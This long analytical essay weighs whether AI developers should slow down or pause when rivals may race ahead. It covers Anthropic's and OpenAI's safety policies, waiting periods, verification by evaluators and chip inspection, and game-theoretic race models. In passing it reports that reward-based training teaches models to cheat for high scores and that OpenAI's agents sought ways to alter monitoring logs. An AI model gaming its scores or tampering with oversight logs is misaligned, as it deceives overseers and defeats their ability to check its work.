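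Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project around the end of 1944, once he knew there was no German bomb. In a 1985 essay, "Leaving the Bomb Project", he explained that the German threat had been his only reason for joining. Almost nobody else left on those grounds. Some colleagues stayed because they were curious whether the bomb would work, some because they hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others because they worried about their careers. The project tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

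By then the organisation had its own momentum and new reasons to continue. Anyone who makes the handover argument today could guard against this by stating in advance what news about a rival would lead them to slow down. If CAISI found that Chinese models had fallen two years behind, for example, American companies might take longer over their own, since Amodei called for pacing in September when the American lead was still fairly short. But competition from other American companies would give each one a reason not to slow down, just as the war with Japan gave the physicists a reason to continue.

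### Regaining lost ground

There was no clear, permanent loss of position in these cases. Google and Anthropic both returned to the front after 2022, and the United States kept its overall military lead despite the broken pause in testing and the Soviet germ programme. But those that held back kept most of what they needed to compete, and neither AI company stopped training models, so the cases are only weak evidence of what would happen to a developer that halted research for a year.

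Rivals never slowed down just because a leader did. Rival companies mostly did what they would have done anyway, but with more customers available. The Soviet government did worse, twice preparing or building weapons in secret while the other side held back and nobody had the right to inspect. This evidence supports the first premise more strongly for states than for companies, and it is strongest against restraint that depends on trust.

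Governments also misjudged their rivals in both directions. American officials overestimated Germany's progress toward an atomic bomb, then underestimated the Soviet Union's, while Soviet officials refused to believe that the United States had given up germ weapons. Outsiders can measure a rival's AI more easily than they could a secret weapons project in 1944, because companies sell access to their models. But companies don't sell access to the unreleased models that would matter most in a race to automate AI research.

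There are only eight cases, and in two of them, the hydrogen bomb and the Manhattan Project, nobody with the power to hold back did so. People also remember these cases because something dramatic followed. If a company delays a model by a month and no rival gains from it, nobody writes a history of it, so the famous cases probably make restraint look more damaging than it usually is. There may be an opposite bias too, since a start-up that waited too long and ran out of money would be forgotten.

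None of the earlier technologies improved itself, which is the largest difference between them and AI that speeds up research. A hydrogen bomb does not help its owner design a better one, and the chatbots of 2022 could do little AI research. During the 28 months Google had to recover from its caution, OpenAI gained customers from its lead but no faster way to do research. Gan's whole timetable for AI that speeds up research lasts only 18 months.

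## Can restraint be made conditional on what rivals do?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published commitments that depend on what their rivals do, and both have rewritten them as competition grew. Governments could make similar commitments to each other, but they would need much better ways to verify compliance.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It defined AI Safety Levels, each pairing a degree of danger with the safeguards a model that dangerous would need. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI.

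The promise always had an exception. In the 2023 version, Anthropic could loosen its own rules in an "extreme emergency", for example if a "clearly bad actor" was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help stop it. The second version, from October 2024, made the exception much easier to use. It applied if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then also press the US government to act.

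METR, which had proposed such policies, suggested a more demanding exception. Before continuing because of its rivals, a developer should try every other way to reduce the danger, including lobbying hard for regulation. It should then tell its staff, board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, quotes METR's wording in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving his personal views. He now thinks the idea relied too much on tests that would show clearly when AI had become dangerous.

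Version 3, published in February 2026, dropped the pause commitment. Williams and Freund point out that it also reversed the default. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strict safeguards for future models and could lower them if competitors did not match them. Now it begins with weaker safeguards and adds stronger ones if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. This matters most when Anthropic can't tell what its competitors are doing, because the weaker safeguards now stay in place instead of the strict ones.

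### What Anthropic promises now

An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, contains three commitments that depend on competitors.

| Situation | Evidence required | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is well ahead | It has a "highly capable" model or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Delay development and deployment until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
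| Its competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, with delays if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safety measure | Strong evidence that the measure is significantly better and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily by delaying |

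A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also counts if AI progress has doubled in speed, automation is a plausible cause, and further acceleration seems likely. Anthropic may be close to meeting the second condition. METR estimated in October that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

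The commitment that applies when Anthropic is well ahead amounts to a promise to use its lead over rivals for safety work instead of further gains in capability. This does little to weaken Anthropic's competitive position, since the delay ends when the lead does. But leads among American companies have mostly lasted weeks or months, so the commitment would seldom require a long delay. If OpenAI were two months behind, the commitment might not apply at all, because a competitor would "soon" have a similar model. Anthropic doesn't define "soon" or say how long a lead has to be to count as significant.

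Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors applies only if all of them are careful. It no longer binds Anthropic if even one company close to the frontier is reckless, or is so secretive that nobody can tell whether it is.

The handover argument describes a close race with at least one careless rival, which is therefore the situation in which Anthropic has not promised to delay. It says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. But if it believes the industry-wide risk from AI is high, and proceeds partly because others would do so anyway, it must justify that decision by publishing a comparison with its competitors and describing what it did to alert the public and the government. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees, must both approve.

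### OpenAI's two clauses

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made the opposite kind of promise. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

One would expect a developer that cared only about having someone careful in front to promise, as OpenAI did, to step aside and help a safe rival that was closer to AGI. But OpenAI left the details to later agreements and never said who would decide whether a rival qualified. To keep that promise in 2026, it would have had to tell its investors and customers that a competitor was closer to AGI and safe enough to deserve its help. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, reports that the principles OpenAI published in April don't mention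 stepping aside. OpenAI does write in them that it expects it may have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further".

OpenAI's current rule about rivals dates from the April 2025 update to its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's counterpart to Anthropic's policy. OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the rule at the time.

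The rule may not last. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework because its Astra model had come near the highest danger level for hacking. OpenAI's new monitoring of models added about 20% to the computing cost, which the company accepted without waiting for a rival to do the same. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* presented these safeguards as part of how the company would set the pace of its own development.

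### Who decides what rivals are doing?

OpenAI's rule depends on a release, which anyone can observe and test. Anthropic's commitments depend on what rivals have built or will soon build, including models they haven't shown to anyone. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in, and will have to use its "best judgment".

A company that wants to carry on will be under pressure to conclude that its rivals are careless or close behind. Karnofsky describes a similar pressure under Anthropic's old policy. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed the next threshold, it might have had to pause, so people felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the model had not crossed it. He doesn't think they made unreasonable decisions. Version 3 of the policy removes much of that pressure but creates a new one, because Anthropic can now end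 a delay by deciding that its lead is no longer significant.

Outsiders could make the decision instead. METR has had staff inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and an evaluator with such access could confirm to each company that the other was meeting an agreed standard, without revealing how the other met it. Anthropic could also commit to delaying whenever its lead on a public index exceeded a fixed threshold, such as three months. This rule would not account for unreleased models, but it would be harder to bend.

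Rivals also have to believe a promise before it can influence them. Anthropic's original pause commitment lasted 29 months, and the company withdrew it without ever having had to pause. Karnofsky, defending the change, wrote that he doesn't believe such a policy will make any frontier company slow down much on its own. If he is right, competitors should have discounted the promise from the start. Anthropic's stock market listing in November could make its promises a little more credible, since investors can sue a company that misleads them, but it also gives the company shareholders who may object to delays.

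Conditional promises to pause can achieve nothing even when they are sincere. If Anthropic will pause once OpenAI does, and OpenAI will pause once Anthropic does, both can keep their word without either ever slowing down. To avoid this, they would need a common starting date, or a pledge that binds everyone once every company on an agreed list has signed.

### Would a pause bring others along?

A developer could break this deadlock by stopping first. Karnofsky argues that Anthropic should not commit to doing so, mainly because a company may lose the ability to show that its models are safe long before it can show convincingly that they are dangerous. He calls this period the "grey zone". In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger protections against biological misuse because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after work that included a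 large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks a company that paused in this zone would mostly seem to be "crying wolf".

Karnofsky also expects rivals to take advantage of a pause. He believes that some companies not far behind the frontier would see one as "an opportunity rather than a warning". He therefore rejects the usual picture of the AI race as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side would prefer that both slow down but gains by racing whatever the other does. In his view, these companies don't want everyone to stop, so a good example would not persuade them to.

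The old policy might also have required a long pause. At the next danger levels, it would probably have required Anthropic to protect its models against theft by governments. Karnofsky saw no way to do that within two years without halting development, potentially for years, or slowing it almost as much. He allows that a unilateral pause to raise the alarm might one day be the best choice, but he opposes promising one in advance, regardless of the evidence and the politics at the time.

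Supporters of a unilateral pause usually have a much shorter one in mind. Anthropic could stop capability research for three months, move everyone to safety work, let outsiders verify that it had done so, and publicly ask OpenAI and Google to join. Those companies' leaders have said they favour slowing down together, so a refusal would embarrass them. Governments would find it hard to dismiss a warning that was costing the company money. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms also seems to have done its business little harm.

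The comparison with the Pentagon dispute is weak because Anthropic kept improving its models throughout it. Anthropic's withholding of Claude Mythos Preview is a better precedent. It got the attention of governments, and OpenAI and Z.ai both later restricted their own models. But there Anthropic could point to a specific, easily understood danger and a partial remedy. A pause over a general fear of losing control has no obvious end. If the company restarted after three months having achieved little, people would take its next warning less seriously.

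Williams and Freund take a position between these two. They were unhappy at first that Anthropic had dropped the commitment. They argue that a pause would have credibly signaled that the company took the risks seriously, and might have stirred others to act on the collective problem. A published report that finds the risk unacceptable but defends going ahead will not have that effect. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their promises. But they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they decided that an honest policy was better than a promise nobody would keep. They add that if the problem is one of collective action, Anthropic must, by its own logic, push harder for regulation than it has.

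Suppose a developer that pauses keeps its lead if rivals follow, and otherwise loses it for good. With the numbers from the earlier worked example, if a much more careless company would take over, a pause is worth trying only if rivals are more than 71% likely to follow. If the successor would be a similar company, a 22% chance is enough. The case for leading by example is therefore strongest among the top American companies, and much weaker if the likely successor is reckless.

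Karnofsky wrote in February 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face and before the heads of rival companies publicly backed Amodei's call for pacing. The grey zone has narrowed since then, and a pause in December 2026 would seem much less like crying wolf than one in February would have. Nobody knows whether the rivals' public support would lead them to match a pause.

### Amodei's three steps

In September, Amodei proposed a plan in which each step brings in more parties. First, every frontier company would take in *embedded evaluators*, outsiders with employee-like access, as Anthropic has already done. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He said the steps need not happen strictly in that order.

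Competition law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, so a pact among companies to release weaker models or delay releases could look like a cartel. The companies would like an exemption, but Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call that request a "ruse". Their suspicion is reasonable, because three or four companies with permission to coordinate could use it to protect their profits as easily as to protect the public. A law that sets the same limits for everyone avoids the problem, since the companies would not have to agree on anything with each other.

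In November Amodei outlined such a law. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models. All frontier companies would have to accept embedded evaluators. The government could block a release, or even internal training, if it posed an unacceptable risk to the public. A "speed limit" would restrict the use of new models to build their successors. Amodei wants any federal law mainly to set minimum standards, so that states could go further in most areas (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

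Amodei also answered the objection about China. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises his view as being that the United States has other ways to hold China back and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. So the head of Anthropic now rejects the state version of the handover argument as a reason against moderate pacing, though he still uses it against a pause. Mowshowitz agrees about precautions, but finds even the best safety practices Anthropic is trying to spread "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence.

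### Other proposals for slowing down together

In a July open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of AI companies called on the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The Internet Governance Project (2026) counted 1,324 signatures and criticized the letter for reviving old fears from 2023. The letter didn't call for a slowdown yet, but without the tools it requested, a conditional promise between rivals is hard to check.

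The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, is voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. SpaceX owns xAI, so this group includes the American developer with the worst safety grade. The safety teams and auditors could provide some of the evidence that a conditional promise needs, though they don't limit how fast a company may go.

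On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. To pass each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. The Next Web reported that they suggested measuring ability by *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

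Here $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the word (or piece of a word) that came next, and $N$ is the number of words. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words, so a lower figure means a better model.

A single number would make a promise much easier to check. But Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied four days later that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Companies can make a model better at tasks by rewarding success, without making it better at predicting text. A limit on perplexity would therefore push them towards that kind of training, which also teaches models to cheat for a high score. Kaplan still published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea.

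China is preparing safety standards at home but has otherwise offered much less. The most concrete joint step is a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the White House announced in September during a Chinese state visit. A hotline helps after an accident and may build some trust, but it doesn't commit either country to slowing down.

### Waiting periods

Amodei's "speed limit" is a waiting period. For 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to improve the capabilities of future models. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. During that time, the company and its evaluators could look for faults in the model before it was used to help design its successor.

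Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimate that such a rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. They assume, generously, that the rule begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. These estimates are middle values from very wide ranges.

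Research doesn't stop during a waiting period, because the company can still use its older models. All it loses is the extra speed that the new one would have given. If the wait is $w$ days and the new model makes research $s$ times as fast as the old one did, the delay for each generation of models is

$$w\left(1-\frac{1}{s}\right)$$

With a 75-day wait and new models that each make research 1.5 times as fast, each generation arrives 25 days later than it otherwise would, for a total of 75 days over three generations. If each new model tripled the speed, the delay would be 50 days per generation. Unlike most other forms of restraint, a waiting period therefore adjusts automatically, causing little delay while AI contributes little to research and more as self-improvement speeds up.

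For the same reason, companies will not readily adopt a long delay on their own. A two-month delay would use up most of a typical lead over another American company. The 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying out is a smaller risk. Lifland expects it to delay the automation of white-collar work by about four weeks, in addition to the two-week delay to automated AI research, and he thinks the practice is valuable in itself.

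Anthropic also announced a delay that sounds larger. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei wrote that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland's model suggests that the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or slightly more, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Both can be right, since the next model may come out six weeks late and cost the company sales while the research that leads to more dangerous models hardly slows.

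One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have turned to other work anyway. Another replied that if the delay was fake, someone inside the company would probably say so. Embedded evaluators could determine whether the delay was real, since they can see what the company had planned.

A waiting period has loopholes too. A company could make many small improvements, none of which counts as "significantly" more capable. It could also let a new model write code for its products or safety tests, and some of that code would be useful in capability research. Lifland prefers to limit how much compute companies may use for AI research, partly because this avoids disputes over whether a model is safe enough. He thinks such disputes are unavoidable if the government has to judge each model, but he still supports giving it the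 power to block dangerous ones.

### Pause first or negotiate first?

The AI Futures Project and Amodei both want an agreement with China, but they disagree about whether the United States should pause before reaching one. Lifland would have it pause first and resume only if the talks failed, and then slowly, while looking for ways to slow China down. Amodei would continue development at a slower pace while seeking China's cooperation, legally requiring American companies to be safer, and maintaining the export controls.

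Amodei and Lifland differ mostly about how much time safety requires. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, and thinks the right choices can make the risk "very small". Lifland believes getting the risk that low would take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so on his view a purely American slowdown can't be enough, and a deal with China is worth a considerable gamble. If Amodei is right about the time, much of the benefit of slowing down is available without China's consent.

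They also disagree about how Beijing would interpret a pause. Lifland thinks it would show that America was serious. The historical record is discouraging, since Soviet officials thought American restraint over germ weapons was a lie. But a halt in AI training could be more convincing if America invited inspectors in, which it did not do then. Amodei's plan keeps up the pressure on China throughout. A shortage of chips gives China a reason to want a deal, but also a reason to suspect that the slowdown is a way to keep it behind, especially when Amodei proposes cooperation and calls for tighter export controls in the same essay.

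Pausing first may leave too little time to negotiate. The talks that began with the pause in nuclear testing in November 1958 took almost five years to produce a treaty. An American pause could probably last a few months before China caught up, so negotiators would have to work far faster, or America would have to restart during the talks. If the two countries negotiate before pausing, a deal gets harder to enforce as both add chips during the talks.

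Lifland's fallback is also open to the bias that affects company promises. Officials in Washington would have to decide whether China was determined to race "come what may", and those who most wanted to resume would be the quickest to conclude that it was. The two governments could reduce that danger by agreeing in advance what would count as a breach.

### What inspectors would have to see

How hard a promise is to verify depends on what it restrains. Anyone can see whether a company has released a model. Outsiders can hardly see a delay in pretraining, or a waiting period, because a waiting period concerns what staff do with a model they already have. Checking a limit on capability requires someone both sides trust to test unreleased models, and checking a limit on compute requires counting chips and knowing something about how they are used.

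Among companies in one country, embedded evaluators can do most of the verification. Amodei calls them the key step for making pacing commitments verifiable, because they can examine training methods as well as finished models. To verify a waiting period, they would need records of which model did which piece of research. Anthropic plans to collect logs of all its critical AI development work and have AI search them for suspicious activity, a goal it calls "eyes on everything". Evaluators could use the same logs if nobody has altered them, but OpenAI's agents looked for ways to alter logs in July.

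Evaluators can find a breach but can't punish one. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that bank supervisors are effective only because they are backed by serious government penalties. The law Amodei outlined in November, after that criticism, would partly address it by giving the government power to block a model.

Two rival states could hardly use the same method, because an inspector with an employee's access to a frontier lab could learn its most valuable secrets. Neither Washington nor Beijing would admit an inspector from the other side. They would have to rely more on inspecting hardware, which reveals much less about the models.

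New chips are the easiest part to track because only a handful of companies make the advanced ones. Governments could register each chip when it leaves the factory and require that it report its approximate location. The Chip Security Act, one of three bills that Amodei supports, would require location checks for exported American chips. China's own chips, and any that smugglers have already delivered, would need a separate count.

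Knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal what it is doing. Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed an answer in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was working on. The developer would keep records of its training runs, and inspectors would later take a sample of chips and check that every snapshot matched a declared run. The sample can be small. If a developer secretly uses a share $f$ of its registered chips, and each of those holds an incriminating snapshot, inspectors who examine $n$ chips at random catch it with probability

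$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If 1% of the chips are used to cheat, a sample of 300 catches at least one of them 95% of the time, even in a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips. But the sample can't include unregistered chips, and the method requires hardware or firmware that both sides trust.

Data centres are harder to hide than single chips. The largest use as much electricity as a city, and their buildings and cooling equipment are visible in satellite images. Inspectors could then try to distinguish training from serving customers. In pretraining, thousands of chips constantly exchange data, so an agreement could restrict the connections between groups of chips while leaving enough bandwidth for customers' requests. This would work less well now than in 2023, because a growing part of training consists of letting a model attempt tasks and rewarding success, and much of that looks like serving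 customers.

Better methods also weaken any fixed limit on compute. If methods kept improving during an agreement at the rate Mertens and colleagues found, the ceiling for each training run would have to fall 7.5-fold roughly every 20 months to hold capability steady, and inspectors would have to find ever smaller clusters. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute accounted for this in a draft treaty of November 2025, which would require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and would restrict some research. These measures would be far more intrusive than counting large data centres.

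The Toda Peace Institute argues that checks inside a coalition of democracies would leave out too much of the world. It wants the United Nations General Assembly to begin work on verification before the next major leap in capability, using arms control methods that worked between countries with little trust in each other. Eventually, it wants a body with wider legitimacy to have the authority to restrict the most dangerous systems. Such a body could take many years to set up. Washington and Beijing could start sooner with something smaller, such as a shared register of large data centres, which would give each some idea of how quickly the other could break a promise.

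## How does the danger of racing compare with the danger of losing the lead?

A careful developer that races may cause a catastrophe itself. If it slows down, it may let someone more dangerous take the lead. Let $R$ be the chance of catastrophe if the careful developer races, $S$ the chance if it slows down and keeps the lead, and $T$ the chance if a rival takes the lead. Let $q$ be the chance that slowing down loses the lead. The total risk from slowing down is then $(1-q)S + qT$. If $S$ is below $R$ and $R$ is below $T$, this is less than $R$ when

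$$q < \frac{R-S}{T-S}$$

The fraction is the risk that slowing down removes if the lead survives, divided by the extra risk if the lead is lost.

Suppose $R$ is 0.20 and $S$ is 0.05. If $T$ is 0.30, slowing down is safer as long as the chance of losing the lead is below 60%. If the rival is more dangerous and $T$ is 0.50, the limit falls to 33%.

If the rival is no more dangerous than the careful developer would be while racing, $T$ is no higher than $R$, and slowing down never increases the risk of catastrophe. At worst, the developer loses the lead to a rival about as dangerous as it would have been if it had raced. If it keeps the lead, the risk is lower. This matters for the company version of the argument, because the company most likely to take the lead from Anthropic is OpenAI, which doesn't look much less careful.

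A rival's success may also be worth less than the careful developer's. Suppose it is worth half as much and $T$ is 0.30. Racing is then worth 0.80, slowing down and keeping the lead is worth 0.95, and slowing down and losing it is worth 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.35. Slowing down is better only if $q$ is below 25%, compared with 60% when only catastrophe counted.

Racing doesn't guarantee the lead either. If a developer that races still has a chance $p$ of losing it, the limit becomes

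$$q < \frac{(R-S)+p(T-R)}{T-S}$$

where $R$ is now the risk if it races and stays ahead. With $T$ at 0.50, a 30% chance of losing the lead anyway raises the limit from 33% to 53%. Leads among American companies have mostly lasted weeks or months, so $p$ is high for them. What counts against slowing down is only the extra chance of losing the lead.

### How long a slowdown?

A longer slowdown gives a developer more time for safety work, which lowers $S$, but it also makes losing the lead more likely. The following table shows how the two effects combine, using invented numbers and holding the risk from racing at 20%.

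| Length of slowdown | $S$ | $q$ | Total risk if $T$ is 40% | Total risk if $T$ is 20% | Total risk if the rival slows too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 15% | 5% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| 6 months | 11% | 30% | 20% | 14% | 11% |
| 12 months | 7% | 80% | 33% | 17% | 7% |

Against a dangerous rival, a three-month slowdown is better than none, but a year-long one is much worse. Against a rival like the developer, every slowdown in the table is better than racing, and six months is the best of them. If the rival slows too, a longer slowdown is always better. So a person can consistently support a short unilateral slowdown, oppose a long one, and want a long one that everybody joins.

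### Rivals react

So far $R$ has been a fixed number, but the danger of racing depends on how hard everyone else is racing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this.

In the model, $n$ teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A high $\mu$ means that capability matters more than cutting corners.

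A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is the *enmity* between teams. Teams don't care who wins when $e=0$, and consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when $e=1$. In the example above, a team values a rival's success half as much as its own, so the enmity is 0.5.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning in place of a rival is worth $se$ to it. But it would have won one time in $n$ anyway, and in those cases the cut adds $\varepsilon$ to the chance of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

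$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at complete safety if this is more than 1. More enmity and more teams both mean less safety.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the outcome depends on the leader's margin over the second team, $\Delta$. To overtake a leader with safety level $s$, the second team would have to go down to $s-\Delta$, so its AI would work with only that probability. If it lets the leader win, it gets $s(1-e)$. It stops trying when the two are equal, so the leader can afford a safety level of

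$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

or complete safety if the margin is larger than $e$. A close race between bitter rivals is therefore the most dangerous kind.

The paper's formulas give these risks of disaster when $\mu$ is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
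| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Halving the enmity between two teams that know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities removes the risk completely. More surprisingly, teams are safest when they lack this information. A team that knows it is weak cuts corners because it has little chance of winning at a high safety level, and a leader that knows its rival is close has to cut corners too. Teams without this information have no reason to panic, so they choose a safety level for an average race.

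AI companies are nearest to the last column, since they publish benchmark scores and can test each other's products. Outside evaluators don't necessarily make a race more dangerous, though, because the harmful information in the model is about capability, and evaluators can also confirm that a rival is taking precautions. Armstrong and colleagues themselves point out that secrecy can hinder trust and agreements.

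Oddly for the handover argument, the model also implies that a team can do better by handing its rival the lead. Suppose there are two teams, with $\mu$ and $e$ both at 0.5, and neither knows its own or the other's capability. Each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and racing is worth 0.375 to each. If one drops out, the other has nobody to beat, so it chooses complete safety and succeeds. That outcome is worth 0.5 to the team that dropped out.

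The reason is that all carelessness in the model comes from competition. The handover argument is about rivals who are careless by nature or mistaken about what is safe, and the model includes no such rivals. A company that drops out today would also leave several others still racing. But the calculation shows that $T$ isn't fixed either. A rival may take more care with a comfortable lead than in a close race, so its conduct while catching up may lead us to overestimate $T$.

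Other models also make the danger depend on competition. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, more goes to speed and less to safety. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan asks why the United States and China are accelerating when, under the standard theory of investment under uncertainty, they should wait. Tan's explanation is a *preemption game*, in which each side moves early for fear that the other will move first.

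Measures that protect a lead can also increase enmity. Beijing dismissed Amodei's September plan, which combined a slowdown with tighter chip controls, as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). By the formula $\Delta/e$, export controls that double the American margin allow twice as much safety if enmity stays the same, but no more than before if they also double enmity.

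### A race in the laboratory

These models assume that competitors calculate perfectly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play such a race for money. They analysed the choices of 338 online recruits, who played in pairs as heads of competing technology companies.

In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. After five rounds, every further round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

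A winner who had chosen Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

| Maximum risk | Share of Unsafe choices after the first round |
|---|---|
| 10% | 64% |
| 60% | 56% |
| 90% | 56% |

When the maximum risk was 90%, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect about 7 units each from a race of average length, while two who always chose Safe would get 59 each. People still chose Unsafe more than half the time. When the maximum risk was 10%, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect 61 units each, slightly more than the 59 from always choosing Safe, so people in that group had little reason to be careful.

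Both of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed. People were no more careful at 90% than at 60%, and their taste for risk, measured beforehand by a choice among gambles, did not predict how they played. The researchers then looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people responded to their opponents. The odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly twice as high if the opponent had just chosen it.

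The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After rounds in which both players chose Safe, each additional step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This effect was barely significant ($p=0.048$) in one version of the analysis, and a little smaller and not significant ($p=0.113$) in another. When the player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe again rose with the player's lead. Winners also chose Unsafe more often than losers, though partly because Unsafe moves a player faster.

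The setback in this game hurts only the winner, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone, including a developer that had stopped. The participants also played for a few pounds, which is a poor substitute for a company's survival. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much competition reduced their care. The results do fit the idea that carelessness spreads from one competitor to another. If so, a developer that races raises its rival's risk as well as its own, and some of the danger people attribute to the rival is a response to the leader.

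### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

People who think restraint is hopeless often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing pays whatever the rival does.

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma and that coordination is harder than it was for nuclear weapons, because AI has both civilian and military uses, compliance is hard to verify, and newcomers can enter the field fairly cheaply. As an example of competition overwhelming good intentions, Dasdan cites the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years despite international talks about weapons. But a drone that works badly doesn't threaten the country that built it. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing must be the better choice even when the other side holds back, and that is doubtful for a technology that could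 kill the winner.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) challenge the claim with a series of payoff tables. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma and change one kind of payoff at a time. The payoffs for one side are as follows.

| What happens | Starting point | With the risks of a race | With doubts about what the winner gains | With the benefits of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
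| Neither side races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| This side races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both sides race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
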